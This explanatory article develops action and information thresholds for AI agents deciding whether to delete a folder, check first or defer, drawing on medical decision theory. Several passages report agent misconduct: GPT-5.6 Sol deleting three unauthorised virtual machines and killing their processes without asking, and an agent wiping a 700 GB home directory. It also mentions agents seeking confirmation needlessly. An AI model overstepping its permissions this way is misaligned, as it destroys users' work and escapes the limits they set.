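# Action thresholds for AI agents: when to act, gather information, or defer to a human

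## The choice an agent faces and the ideas needed to analyse it

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by using software tools to do things like read and delete files, run commands, and send messages. It often has to choose what to do while uncertain. Suppose a developer asks an agent to free disk space on a laptop, and the agent finds a large folder. The folder is probably disposable output that a build script could recreate, but it might hold the only copy of last month's results. The agent can delete the folder, leave it, check whether a build script regenerates it, or let the developer decide. The theory of action thresholds addresses how sure the agent should be before it deletes the folder, and when checking or deferring to the developer is worth the effort.

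The example is an everyday one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) warns that a simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can mask commands that destroy data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* (August 2026) reported that Sebastien Guillemot lost 700 GB of data, including a week's work, while working with Anthropic's Claude on a script to delete the temporary files that agents leave behind. The loss happened during a safety test of the script, so it is better evidence of the harm a wrong deletion can do than of an agent weighing a choice badly.

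### The four options

- To act is to delete the folder now, on the evidence already in hand.
- To leave things alone is to keep the folder and move on. The disk stays as full as it was.
- To gather information is to look something up, run a check or ask a question, and then choose. The decision stays with the agent.
- To defer is to hand the decision itself to a person or another system. Many papers write "escalate" for this.

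Gathering information is the broadest of these. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, borrow a distinction from cognitive science between pragmatic actions, which change the world towards a goal, and epistemic actions, which improve the evidence for a later choice. Turning one face of a Rubik's Cube is pragmatic. Rotating the whole cube to see its far side is epistemic, since no piece moves relative to any other. They describe three kinds of epistemic action, and the folder has room for all of them. The agent can acquire a missing fact by reading the build script. It can transform what it already has, say by sorting the folder's files by date so that one edited by hand last Tuesday stands out. Or it can probe: copy the project elsewhere without the folder, run the build there, and see whether the folder comes back. (Doing that to the live project would be a probe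 and a deletion at once.)

Asking the user a question also counts as gathering information, as long as the agent still makes the decision. Whether the agent should look or ask depends mostly on who has the fact. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, use a case close to this one: a user asks an agent to delete a folder called "Q3 Drafts" and says it is empty, but the folder's record shows one item. Their rule is to look when a read-only call can settle the claim and to ask the user when none can. A routing prompt in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) makes the same distinction, reserving questions for what only the user can answer, such as a preference. Questions take up a person's attention, which other agents may also need. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) describe two coding agents that stop at the same moment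 to wait for the same person. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other whether a coupon and a loyalty discount combine.

### Permission and deferral

Asking for a fact and asking for permission can look identical on a screen. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that need to contact people, illustrates both with one example. An agent repairing a crashed service finds two configuration files and lacks a fact, namely which one is active, so it asks an engineer, who picks the production file. The agent applies its patch and then intends to restart the production cluster. It now has the facts it needs, but the protocol flags a restart as critical, so the agent must wait until a person approves.

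A user who answers an agent's factual question has not thereby consented to an action. In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), a customer-service agent may ask why a customer wants to cancel, and the reply fills in a required value without authorising the cancellation. Approval there covers one exact action, once, and the agent has to ask again if the action changes. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) make the same distinction in their list of reasons for an agent to pause. A detail may be missing (a manager says to give Sarah a bonus without specifying which Sarah or how much), the agent may have been unable to confirm some state of the world, or it may lack authority for a high-impact step. Information resolves the first two problems, but the third requires consent. They want policy, rather than the model's interpretation of the request, to determine which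 steps need consent.

An agent can therefore need consent at any level of confidence, even 0.999. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as something developers choose separately from capability. They may design even a very capable agent so that it must consult its user before every action.

Deferring goes further than asking permission, because the person makes the choice rather than just having the chance to block the agent's. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives a clear example. A language model predicts whether a lender approved a loan application, then either implements its prediction or escalates, which leaves the decision to a human and takes up that person's time.

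In the folder example, we assume that the developer's instruction already covers anything disposable, so the agent lacks only one fact, which is whether the folder is disposable. This assumption makes the mathematics much simpler, but real agents can't always make it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user who authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could not find those names in one namespace. Without asking, it substituted three other machines, which it had no permission to delete, and killed the processes running on them. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of them might be lost.

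### Where the analysis comes from

Software designers have thought about this choice for decades, using theory that came mostly from other fields. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald recast statistics as choosing among actions that carry losses. Ronald Howard showed in 1966 how to calculate the value of learning something before deciding. In 1970, C. K. Chow analysed pattern recognisers that may reject an unclear input instead of guessing, and in 1975 and 1980 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out when a doctor should withhold treatment, test, or treat. Eric Horvitz applied this reasoning to office software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His LookOut system estimated, from the text of an email, the probability that its reader wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked, or filled in an appointment. If LookOut guessed wrong, the user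 got an unwanted calendar window. Agents built on language models make the same kind of choice with access to people's files and credentials, which makes the theory urgent. Research on these agents is recent. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) reviewed a core of 120 papers and found almost nothing focused on agents before 2024. The newest models seem to behave better. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in its tests.

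### Probability and Bayes' rule

The folder either is disposable or it isn't, and chance plays no part in which. The probability that it is disposable, p, is the agent's degree of belief based on its evidence, on a scale from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). An agent that has read the project's documentation can reasonably assign the same folder a different p from one that has seen only the folder's name. Whether an agent's probabilities can be trusted depends on how well calibrated they are. If they are well calibrated, about nine in ten of the folders it rates at 0.9 will turn out to be disposable.

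Bayes' rule gives the new probability once a piece of evidence comes in. Multiply the old probability of each possibility by how likely that possibility made the evidence, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

P(disposable, given the evidence) = P(evidence if disposable) × p / [P(evidence if disposable) × p + P(evidence if not disposable) × (1 − p)]

Say the agent starts at p = 0.9 and searches the build scripts for the folder's name. Suppose the scripts list 80% of disposable folders as output directories, but also 10% of folders that are not disposable, because people sometimes save their own work in an output directory. Out of 100 folders like this one, 90 are disposable, and the scripts list 72 of them. The other ten are not disposable, and the scripts list one of them. If the agent finds the name, p rises to 72/73, or about 0.986. If it doesn't, 18 disposable folders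 and 9 others remain, so p drops to 18/27, or about 0.67.

The fall is much bigger than the rise but less likely (27 cases in 100 against 73), so the agent's confidence after the check averages exactly 0.9, the same as before it. On average, no check makes an agent that updates properly more confident, so searching "for confirmation" is a mistake. A check helps only if some of its results would change the agent's choice.

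The 80% and the 10% are invented. With a real folder, the agent would have to estimate them, and much of the practical difficulty is in doing so. A search that finds nothing is also evidence. Wang and colleagues apply the same rule to an agent searching old records for a missing requirement, where each failed search makes it more likely that the records never contained it.

### Expected value and the numbers of the example

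The agent needs more than a probability to decide what to do, because the deletion's two possible outcomes are not equally important. Expected value accounts for this difference. It is calculated by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

Two quantities describe the stakes. The benefit, B, is what the developer gains if the agent deletes the folder and it was disposable. The harm, H, is what the developer loses if the agent deletes it and it was not. Both compare deleting with not deleting, so leaving the folder alone is worth exactly 0. Set B = 1, which just fixes the unit, and H = 19, which makes a wrong deletion nineteen times as bad as a right one is good. The expected value of deleting is then

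p × 1 − (1 − p) × 19.

At p = 0.9, the expected value is 0.9 − 1.9 = −1, so deleting the folder is a bad bet even though it is nine times as likely to be disposable as not. Finding the folder's name in a build script raises p to 0.986 and the expected value to about +0.73, while searching and finding nothing lowers p to 0.67 and the expected value to roughly −5.7.

| What the agent knows | p | Expected value of deleting | Expected value of leaving alone |
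|---|---|---|---|
| Has not searched the build scripts | 0.90 | −1.00 | 0 |
| A build script names the folder | 0.986 | +0.73 | 0 |
| No build script names it | 0.67 | −5.67 | 0 |

Two numbers, B and H, are enough to analyse a choice between acting and not acting, even though there are four possible outcomes (delete or not, disposable or not). Horvitz assigns each outcome its own utility, a number for how good it is for the user, but only two differences between these utilities affect the choice. B is the utility of acting minus that of not acting when the user wants the action, and H is the utility of not acting minus that of acting when the user doesn't want it.

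Horvitz also points out that these utilities change with circumstances; an unwanted calendar window is worse for someone concentrating on other work. In the folder example, a fresh backup would bring H far below 19, and a disk about to fill up and stop an overnight job would raise B well above 1. Some considerations may not belong in the sum. Liu and colleagues, writing about the downsides of gathering evidence, note that privacy and safety may act as constraints, which the agent must respect whatever it stands to gain.

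### A bad probability or a bad threshold

Two agents might both delete the folder when the evidence supports p = 0.9. The first misjudges the evidence and works with 0.99, so its probability is wrong. The second correctly arrives at 0.9 but treats it as high enough to act on, although at these stakes it isn't. Its error is in its action threshold, the probability above which acting beats the best alternative. Both kinds of error can also make an agent too cautious. It may rate an obviously disposable folder at 0.6, or rate it at 0.999 and still ask the developer. OpenAI tests for a version of this last behaviour, in which an agent seeks confirmation although the task is clear and no policy requires it.

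A single action usually doesn't reveal which error caused it. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been wrongly confident that it had found the right virtual machines, or it may have been unsure and gone ahead anyway. OpenAI's account of such incidents points to eagerness to finish the task and a habit of treating anything the user has not clearly prohibited as allowed. That explanation is partly about permission rather than probability.

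DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju separated the two errors. They gave eight language models a stated accuracy with each case, for instance that 91% of loan applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. They defined a model's implicit threshold as the stated accuracy at which it escalated half the time. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, which means the fitted line had Llama escalating more than half the time even at perfect accuracy. They then withheld the stated accuracy and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. These self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while the models' actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

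The two measures did not go together. Mixtral 8x7B had the most inflated self-estimate, 97%, and a very high threshold, so it was both overconfident and cautious. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate was about right on average, and it acted readily. Eight models are too few to establish that the two properties are independent in general. The self-estimates also come from the same fitted curves as the thresholds, so the measurements aren't fully separate. But these eight are enough to show that a developer can't infer one property from the other.

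The difference would hardly matter if an agent's probabilities were all too high by the same amount. If that amount were 0.05, the agent would behave exactly like a well-calibrated agent whose threshold is 0.05 lower, and a developer could cancel the error by raising the threshold. GPT-5-mini illustrates why this usually won't work. It underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loan applications and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments, so a higher threshold that helped with the comments would have made it act even less often on the loans.

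## When to act: the threshold set by unequal costs

Deleting the folder was a bad bet at p = 0.9 and a good one at p = 0.986, so the two options must be worth the same at some probability in between. In 1975 Pauker and Kassirer worked out that probability for a doctor who has no further test to order and must decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. An agent that can neither check nor ask faces the same choice.

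### The derivation

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the argument with one utility for each of the four outcomes:

| | Action is right (probability p) | Action is wrong (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U₁ | U₂ |
| Don't act | U₃ | U₄ |

The expected value of acting is pU₁ + (1 − p)U₂, and that of not acting is pU₃ + (1 − p)U₄. Subtracting the value of not acting and grouping the terms gives

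p(U₁ − U₃) − (1 − p)(U₄ − U₂).

U₁ − U₃ is B and U₄ − U₂ is H, so acting beats not acting when pB > (1 − p)H. Moving the pH term to the left gives p(B + H) > H, or

p > H / (B + H) = 1 / (1 + B/H).

For the folder, B = 1 and H = 19, so the action threshold is 19/20 = 0.95.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H, so the units don't matter. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, reached the same result for programs that classify cases when some mistakes are worse than others. He also warned about errors in assigning costs, such as one in the cost table published with a set of German loan applications. In that table, rejecting a good customer costs the bank 1, approving a bad one costs 5, and correct decisions cost nothing. But a rejected applicant leaves the bank with the same money whether or not he would have repaid, so the two entries for rejection should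 be equal. The error makes the totals wrong but doesn't change the threshold in this case, because B is still 1 and H is still 5. The bank should lend when the chance of repayment exceeds 5/6.

Counting the same effect twice changes the threshold. Suppose a designer enters the freed disk space as a gain from deleting the folder and the lack of that space as a cost of keeping the folder. B doubles to 2, and the threshold drops to 19/21, about 0.905.

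### When inaction is the expensive mistake

Now suppose the numbers are swapped. The agent notices a garbled line in a log, which might mean that last night's backup failed. If it did fail, running it again protects the developer's work (B = 19). If it didn't, the agent wastes a few minutes of network traffic (H = 1). The threshold is 1/20 = 0.05. At p = 0.1, the expected value of running the backup again is 0.1 × 19 − 0.9 × 1 = +1, so the agent should do it even though the existing backup is probably fine.

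Doctors may treat for malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. *Rational decision making in medicine* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale, 2017) cites an estimate that treatment for suspected tuberculosis does about 36 times as much good to a patient who has the disease as harm to one who doesn't. The threshold for treatment is therefore a 1/37, or 2.7%, probability of disease. For patients exactly at that threshold, a doctor would be right to treat 36 people without tuberculosis for every one who had it.

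### Why one cut-off can't serve every action

No single cut-off works for both actions, because deleting the folder is worthwhile only above p = 0.95, while rerunning the backup is worthwhile above p = 0.05. Under the rule "act when at least 80% sure", an agent would delete the folder at p = 0.9, for an expected loss of 1, and would decline to rerun the backup at p = 0.5, forgoing an expected gain of 9. Raising the cut-off would prevent more bad deletions but also block more worthwhile reruns, and lowering it would have the opposite effect.

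Sorting actions by type isn't enough either, because the stakes can vary within a type. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment of x dollars. In his illustrative figures, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 and approving it loses the bank x. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, and approving it earns 2% of x. So refusal has B = 20 + x and H = 20 + 0.02x. The bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40%, a $100 payment above 15%, and a $1,000 payment above 4%. It should therefore refuse $1,000 payments that have a 5% chance of fraud, even though most of them are legitimate.

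Standard machine-learning methods are designed to maximize accuracy, which Elkan notes is equivalent to using a cut-off of 0.5. That cut-off is correct only when B equals H. Developers often adjusted for unequal costs by changing the mix of examples in the training data until the program made the right decisions. Elkan advised against this for the standard methods he examined, and recommended training on the data as they are and then applying the costs to the resulting probabilities. Separating these steps also lets a developer check whether an error comes from the probability or the threshold. The software library scikit-learn now has a tool for tuning a classifier's cut-off to gains and costs, and its documentation uses the German loans as an example.

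### Where B and H come from, and whose they are

The formula needs two numbers that users rarely state. One way to get them is to have people discuss and score the possible harms. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, ran sessions with 95 postgraduate students, nearly all of them doctors. Each group listed and discussed the harms of acting wrongly and of wrongly holding back, and then each member divided 100 points among them. The share of points given to the harms of acting wrongly is the threshold, H/(B + H), because the harm of wrongly holding back is the benefit forgone, B.

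The thresholds depended a good deal on each group's discussion. Two groups considered when to move an HIV patient to second-line drugs without a reliable test of whether the first drugs had failed. One set the threshold at 24%. The other set it at 46%, then at 42% after weighing the harms again. The group with the lower threshold had listed four harms of switching needlessly and seven of failing to switch, while the other had listed seven and six. Jacobs and colleagues suspect that a longer list of harms on one side would have attracted more points. They also noticed that people insisted on avoiding death without asking how often the wrong choice would cause one. A harm should count in proportion to its probability as well as its severity, so the H of 19 for the folder already has to be an average over contents that nobody would miss and contents that somebody would miss badly.

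The harms may also fall on different people. Another group considered whether, early in the pandemic, to isolate someone who might have COVID-19. The person isolated bears much of the harm from needless isolation, while the people he would infect bear much of the harm from a failure to isolate him. Adding these harms together requires a judgement about how much each person counts, which the formula can't provide. The panels on tuberculosis and HIV also had no current or former patients as members.

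Edgell, McCabe and LaJoie, in *Two Dimension Threshold Model for Medical Decision Making*, argue that for some conditions patients' values vary as much as the probability of disease does. Carpal tunnel syndrome, for example, bothers some people far more than others. In their model, every treated patient bears a cost C, and a perfect cure would improve the patient's life by U, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the treatment always cures the disease, treating is worthwhile when p × U > C, where p is the probability of disease. With C = 0.1, a patient with U = 0.5 should accept treatment at any probability above 20%, and one with U = 0.2 only above 50%. A patient with U = 0.05 should decline treatment even if they certainly have the disease.

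The same goes for two developers with identical folders when only one has a recent backup. H is much smaller for her because she can undo the deletion, so an agent that uses an average H for both will be too cautious with her folder and not cautious enough with her colleague's.

### Counting the outcome once

The 1975 formula assumes that the probability of disease and the utilities of the outcomes are independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues (2018) study cases where they aren't, because doctors define the disease by the event that treatment should prevent. Their example is whether a patient who has had one blood clot and six to twelve months of treatment should keep taking an anticoagulant. In the trial they use, 7.1% of patients on placebo had another clot, against 1.3% on the drug rivaroxaban, a relative reduction of 81.2%. They put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8%.

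The original formula gives an implausible threshold of 83% if we use these figures and count a bleed as exactly as bad as a clot. The drug prevents about 5.8 clots per hundred patients and causes 4.8 bleeds, so B is about 1.0 and H is 4.8. The mistake is in what p refers to. If "having the disease" means having a new clot, then p is the chance of a clot, which B already includes as the 7.1%, so the calculation discounts the benefit twice.

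Their remedy is to take the patient's predisposition to clots as certain (p = 1) and look for a threshold in the risk itself. Treating is worthwhile when the clots prevented outweigh the bleeds caused, so the untreated risk has to exceed the risk of bleeding divided by the relative reduction:

4.8% / 0.812 = 5.9%.

The 7.1% risk in the placebo group is above this threshold. Djulbegovic and colleagues then multiply the bleeding risk by a weight for how bad the patient thinks a bleed is compared with a clot. Most patients put this weight at about three quarters, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. For those who would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, the threshold is 0.3%. Djulbegovic and colleagues observe that this range includes the risk levels in clinical guidelines, but the match is weaker than it appears because the guidelines' levels of 3%, 15% and 30% are risks over five years, while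 the trial lasted six to twelve months.

An agent can make the same mistake with any preventive action. Suppose a service has a 10% chance of crashing tonight, and a crash would do 100 units of harm. A restart would prevent 80% of crashes, but it would always drop connections, which does 5 units of harm. The restart prevents an expected 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 units of harm, more than the 5 it causes, so it is worthwhile. If the agent records 8 as the benefit and then multiplies by the 10% again, it gets 0.8 and doesn't restart the service.

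### Regret and intuition

Some researchers start from how people feel about their mistakes. In *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010) ask a doctor to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would regret failing to give a treatment the patient needed and how much they would regret giving one the patient didn't need. Ratings of 60 and 30 yield a threshold of 1/(1 + 60/30), or 33%. This is Pauker and Kassirer's formula with regrets in place of B and H. The paper shows that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent, so its contribution is a quick way to ask for the numbers.

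Regret changes the threshold only if it is out of proportion to the loss behind it. Fujii and Osaki (2018), in *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions*, think it most realistic that regret grows faster than the loss. Their example has a benefit of 0.45 and a harm of 0.2, with regret and its opposite, rejoicing, growing as the cube of the difference in outcomes. Someone indifferent to regret has a threshold of 0.2/0.65, or 31%. If regret has a weight of 3 in their formula, the threshold falls to 20%, so a person with a 25% chance of serious illness would seek treatment instead of staying at home. They concentrate on treatments whose benefit exceeds their harm. When the harm is larger, as it is for the folder, the same formula raises the threshold. Regret of this kind therefore lowers thresholds that were already low and raises those that were already high. Regret that grew more slowly than the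 loss would do the opposite.

A third version mixes calculation with intuition. In Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2012), in *Dual processing model of medical decision-making*, Pauker himself was a co-author. They assume that intuition ignores probabilities and gives every possible outcome equal weight, while deliberation computes expected values properly. If γ is the share of the decision that intuition controls, and b and h are the benefit and harm as the doctor feels them, then

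threshold = H/(B + H) × [1 + γ/(2(1 − γ)) × (h/H) × (1 − b/h)].

When the doctor feels the benefit as larger than the harm, the last bracket is negative and the threshold falls below the calculated one; it rises if the harm feels larger. With γ = 0.5, h equal to H, and b twice h, the threshold halves. Djulbegovic and colleagues intend this as a rough description of what doctors do. It is a poor guide to what an agent ought to do, since an agent should not ignore probabilities. There is a better case for counting regret, because if a user would be miserable for a month over a lost folder, that misery is part of H.

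The 2017 paper goes further, arguing that whether a threshold is rational depends on the theory chosen, and that different clinical situations suit different theories. Taken literally, this would mean that almost any threshold counts as rational under some theory. It is safer to treat the argument as a reminder to check which consequences B and H leave out.

### Catastrophic harms and harms nobody can price

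*A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* (Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, 1999) points out that the 1975 paper assumes a finite benefit and a finite cost, and that two of the axioms behind expected utility are contentious. One requires a decision-maker to be able to rank every possible outcome. The other, continuity, implies that some chance of a disaster is small enough to accept for the sake of an ordinary gain. An agent that rejects continuity for, say, the loss of a hospital's records has in effect an infinite H and a threshold of 1. It would never act, because evidence never makes p exactly 1.

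Treating a harm as infinite often fails because acting and not acting can both lead to such a harm. A patient on anticoagulants can die of a bleed, and one off them can die of a clot. If each death is infinitely bad, H/B is undefined and the doctor cannot use it to compare the options. A very large but finite H avoids this. If H is 10,000 times B, the threshold is about 0.9999. But the agent then has to tell a probability of 0.9999 from one of 0.999, and checking that it can would take tens of thousands of similar cases. For harms this large, it may be more sensible to take the action off the agent's list, or to require a person's consent, than to trust the arithmetic. A blanket ban, however, also stops the agent when the action would have been harmless.

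Harms that people can't quantify are a different and more tractable problem. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-test and Post-test Probabilities to Medical Decision Making*, think doctors never took up the 1975 formula mainly because it requires explicit values for the harms. They instead start with the probability p, compute (1 − p)/p, and ask whether failing to act when one should is at least that many times as bad as acting when one shouldn't. At p = 20% the ratio is 4. In their example, a healthy 35-year-old woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and has about a 6% chance of developing them, so the ratio is about 16. They judge that leaving her untreated might well do more harm than needless antibiotics, but not 16 times more, so they would wait.

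For the folder at p = 0.9, the equivalent question is whether losing wanted files would be more than nine times as bad as freeing the space would be good. Most developers could answer that without settling on 19. If the answer is "about nine times", the method doesn't determine which option is better, but the two then have nearly the same expected value, so the wrong choice would lose little.

### Whether doctors behave this way

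In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave six written cases to 41 participants, all but two of them practising physicians. Three cases concerned pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs, and three concerned acute myeloid leukaemia. For each disease, one case had a medium ratio of benefit to harm, one a low ratio and one a high ratio. Every embolism case gave the probability of disease as 50%, and the instructions included the calculated threshold for the first case of each disease. The physicians also rated their regret on Tsalatsanis and colleagues' two scales.

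| Ratio of benefit to harm | Would treat embolism | Would treat leukaemia |
|---|---|---|
| High (low threshold) | 100% | 88% |
| Middling | 98% | 66% |
| Low (high threshold) | 39% | 20% |

The physicians' decisions shifted in the direction the theory predicts, but many still differed from what it recommends. The published counts imply that expected utility favoured treatment in all six cases, so in the low-ratio embolism case 61% of physicians declined a treatment the calculation supported. Across all 246 decisions, the expected-utility threshold matched 68%, the regret threshold 76% and the dual-process threshold 85%.

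The dual-process model fitted best, but it and the regret model had the advantage of using each physician's own ratings, while the expected-utility model used one set of figures from the medical literature for everybody. In the high-ratio embolism case, the dual-process model matched 73% of decisions, while plain expected utility matched 100%. In the low-ratio embolism case, the median physician rated the benefit and the harm as almost equal, which implies a threshold of about 51%, just above the stated probability of 50%. A simpler explanation may be that many of those who declined applied the ordinary formula to their own values of B and H.

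Nixon and colleagues suggest that the probabilities doctors report also reflect how bad they think each kind of error would be. In an earlier survey, 553 practitioners greatly overestimated how likely their patients were to have various diseases. Nixon and colleagues show that these estimates make sense if the practitioners were really reporting how inclined they were to act and, for pneumonia, for example, thought a missed case about 16 times as bad as a needless treatment. A separate study of attitudes to pneumonia found a ratio of about 15. The similar ratios give the explanation some support, but it assumes that the doctors' private probabilities were accurate, and some cost ratio can account for almost any overestimate. An agent that adjusted its probabilities in this way would count the harm of missing something twice, once in p and again in the threshold.

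Thresholds differ between countries too. In *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds* (2015), Ebell, Locatelli and Senn showed 200 clinicians cases with randomly varied probabilities of disease and asked whether they would rule the disease out, test for it or treat it. The threshold for treating acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, was a 76% probability of disease among American physicians and 58% among Swiss physicians. For influenza the American threshold was lower, at 55% compared with 68%, though that difference could be due to chance. These figures aren't quite thresholds in the 1975 sense, because the clinicians could also order a test. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives separate thresholds for that situation.

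The same group of doctors can have different thresholds for one decision, depending on how the thresholds are measured. Jacobs and colleagues had some of their students both weigh harms and judge written cases. For treating drug-resistant tuberculosis, weighing harms gave a threshold of 50% to 53%, while judging cases gave 36%. For isolating a possible COVID-19 patient, the thresholds were 43% and 24%. When judging cases, the students acted on weaker evidence than their own weighing of the harms would justify. Similarly, a developer who asks users how harmful a wrong deletion would be could easily arrive at a different threshold from one who infers that harm from what the same users delete.

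## When to check first: two thresholds and the value of information

Ebell and colleagues' clinicians could order a test before treating, and an agent can often run a check before deleting. For example, it could rebuild a copy of the project without the folder, with the check passing if the folder comes back. The check's sensitivity, Se, is the share of disposable folders that pass, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of other folders that fail. We assume Se = 0.9 because the build won't recreate disposable folders that came from some other tool. We assume Sp = 0.95 because the build will sometimes recreate a folder where someone has also saved their own work. The time and computing the check uses count as a loss of R = 0.05, a twentieth of the benefit of freeing the space.

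### Deriving the two thresholds

Leaving the folder alone is still worth 0, and deleting it at once is still worth pB − (1 − p)H. The new option is to run the check and delete the folder only if it passes. The developer gains B if the folder is disposable and passes, loses H if it isn't disposable but passes anyway, and pays R either way:

p × Se × B − (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H − R.

Checking beats leaving the folder alone when this is above 0. Collecting the terms in p gives the lower information threshold:

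p > [(1 − Sp)H + R] / [(1 − Sp)H + Se × B].

Compared with deleting at once, checking saves H whenever it catches a folder that isn't disposable, and forgoes B whenever a disposable folder fails. It is the better option when (1 − p) × Sp × H − p × (1 − Se) × B exceeds R, which gives the upper information threshold:

p < [Sp × H − R] / [Sp × H + (1 − Se)B].

Pauker and Kassirer derived both thresholds in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, calling the lower the "testing" threshold and the upper the "test-treatment" threshold. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, gets the same formulas by adding up the losses from mistakes, where B is the loss from failing to treat someone who is ill.

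For the folder, the lower threshold is 1.00/1.85, or about 0.54, and the upper one is 18.00/18.15, or about 0.992.

| p | Leave alone | Delete now | Check, delete if it passes | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | −13.00 | −0.45 | Leave alone |
| 0.90 | 0 | −1.00 | +0.67 | Check |
| 0.97 | 0 | +0.40 | +0.79 | Check |
| 0.995 | 0 | +0.90 | +0.84 | Delete now |

Without a check, the agent should delete the folder if p is above 0.95. If a check is available, the agent should require a higher p before deleting without checking, because it now has a better alternative. After checking, it should still use the 0.95 threshold to decide whether to delete. If p starts at 0.9, a pass raises it to 0.994 and a failure lowers it to 0.486, so the agent deletes the folder after a pass and keeps it after a failure.

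*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes another way to find the thresholds, using Bayes' rule. The calculation is quickest in odds, p/(1 − p). A pass multiplies the odds by Se/(1 − Sp) = 18, and the odds at the action threshold are 19 to 1. A pass can therefore justify deletion only if the odds start above 19/18, a probability of 0.514. A failure multiplies the odds by (1 − Se)/Sp, about 0.105, so it can stop a deletion only if p starts below 0.9945. These are the two thresholds when the check has zero cost. A cost of 0.05 moves them inward to 0.54 and 0.992.

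Agents often have several checks to choose from. The search of the build scripts had a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. If running it subtracts only 0.01 from the payoff, a fifth of what the rebuild subtracts, it is worth running when p is between about 0.71 and 0.988, which is still a narrower range than the rebuild's. At p = 0.9 the search has a net value of 0.52 and the rebuild 0.665, so the agent should run the rebuild if it runs only one. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) compares medical tests in the same way and shows that the best test can change with the probability of disease.

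### When a check costs too much

Raising R pushes both thresholds towards 0.95:

| Cost of the check, R | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.514 | 0.994 |
| 0.05 | 0.541 | 0.992 |
| 0.20 | 0.622 | 0.983 |
| 0.50 | 0.784 | 0.967 |
| 0.80 | 0.946 | 0.9504 |
| 0.8075 | 0.950 | 0.950 |

The two thresholds meet when the check costs 0.8075, and above that cost the agent should not run the check at any probability. Böttcher and Felder show that a test is worth most exactly at the action threshold, where its value before costs is p × (Se + Sp − 1) × B. Here that is 0.95 × 0.85 × 1 = 0.8075. An agent at the threshold has no preference between acting and not acting, so any evidence will decide the choice between them.

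Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, found a case in which including prices eliminated the interval where testing is the best choice. International guidelines called for a rapid malaria test for patients with fever in rural Burkina Faso, where malaria caused about 25% of rainy-season fevers in patients aged five or over. When Bisoffi and colleagues counted only deaths, the thresholds were 3% and 60.9%. The 25% figure lies between them, so these patients should have been tested. They then added the prices of the drug and the test, and valued each death averted at €3,150. At that valuation, the test was worth using only if it cost less than €0.64, and it cost €0.71. The action threshold for the standard drug was 52.5%, so the best choice was neither to test nor to treat. With a cheaper drug, the action threshold fell to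 about 10%, and the best choice was to treat everyone without testing.

The recommendation changed twice while the probability of malaria stayed at 25%. It also depends heavily on the €3,150 value. At €525, the other value tested, the standard drug wasn't worth giving even to an adult who certainly had malaria.

### The value of information

The thresholds are a special case of a more general calculation, which Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out in 1961 and Ronald Howard developed in *Information Value Theory* (1966). The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after learning something, compared with deciding now. To calculate it for any number of actions and possible answers:

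1. For each possible answer, update the probabilities and find the expected value of the best action.
2. Average those values, weighting each by the probability of its answer.
3. Subtract the expected value of the best action now.

A check is worth running if the value of its result exceeds its cost, R. With two actions and a check that either passes or fails, the value equals R at the two information thresholds. According to Böttcher and Felder, Peirce had already used the formula for the low-probability case in 1884 to calculate the profit from predicting tornadoes.

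An agent with perfect information would know for certain whether the folder is disposable and delete it only if it is. At p = 0.9, that would happen nine times out of ten, for an expected value of 0.9. Without more information, the agent's best option is to leave the folder alone, which is worth 0, so perfect information is worth 0.9. The rebuild gives imperfect information. It leads to a correct deletion with probability 0.81 and a wrong one with probability 0.005, so it is worth 0.81 − 0.005 × 19 = 0.715 before its cost and 0.665 after. No check can be worth more than perfect information, so the agent can reject any check that costs more than 0.9 without estimating its accuracy.

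### Information that can't change the decision

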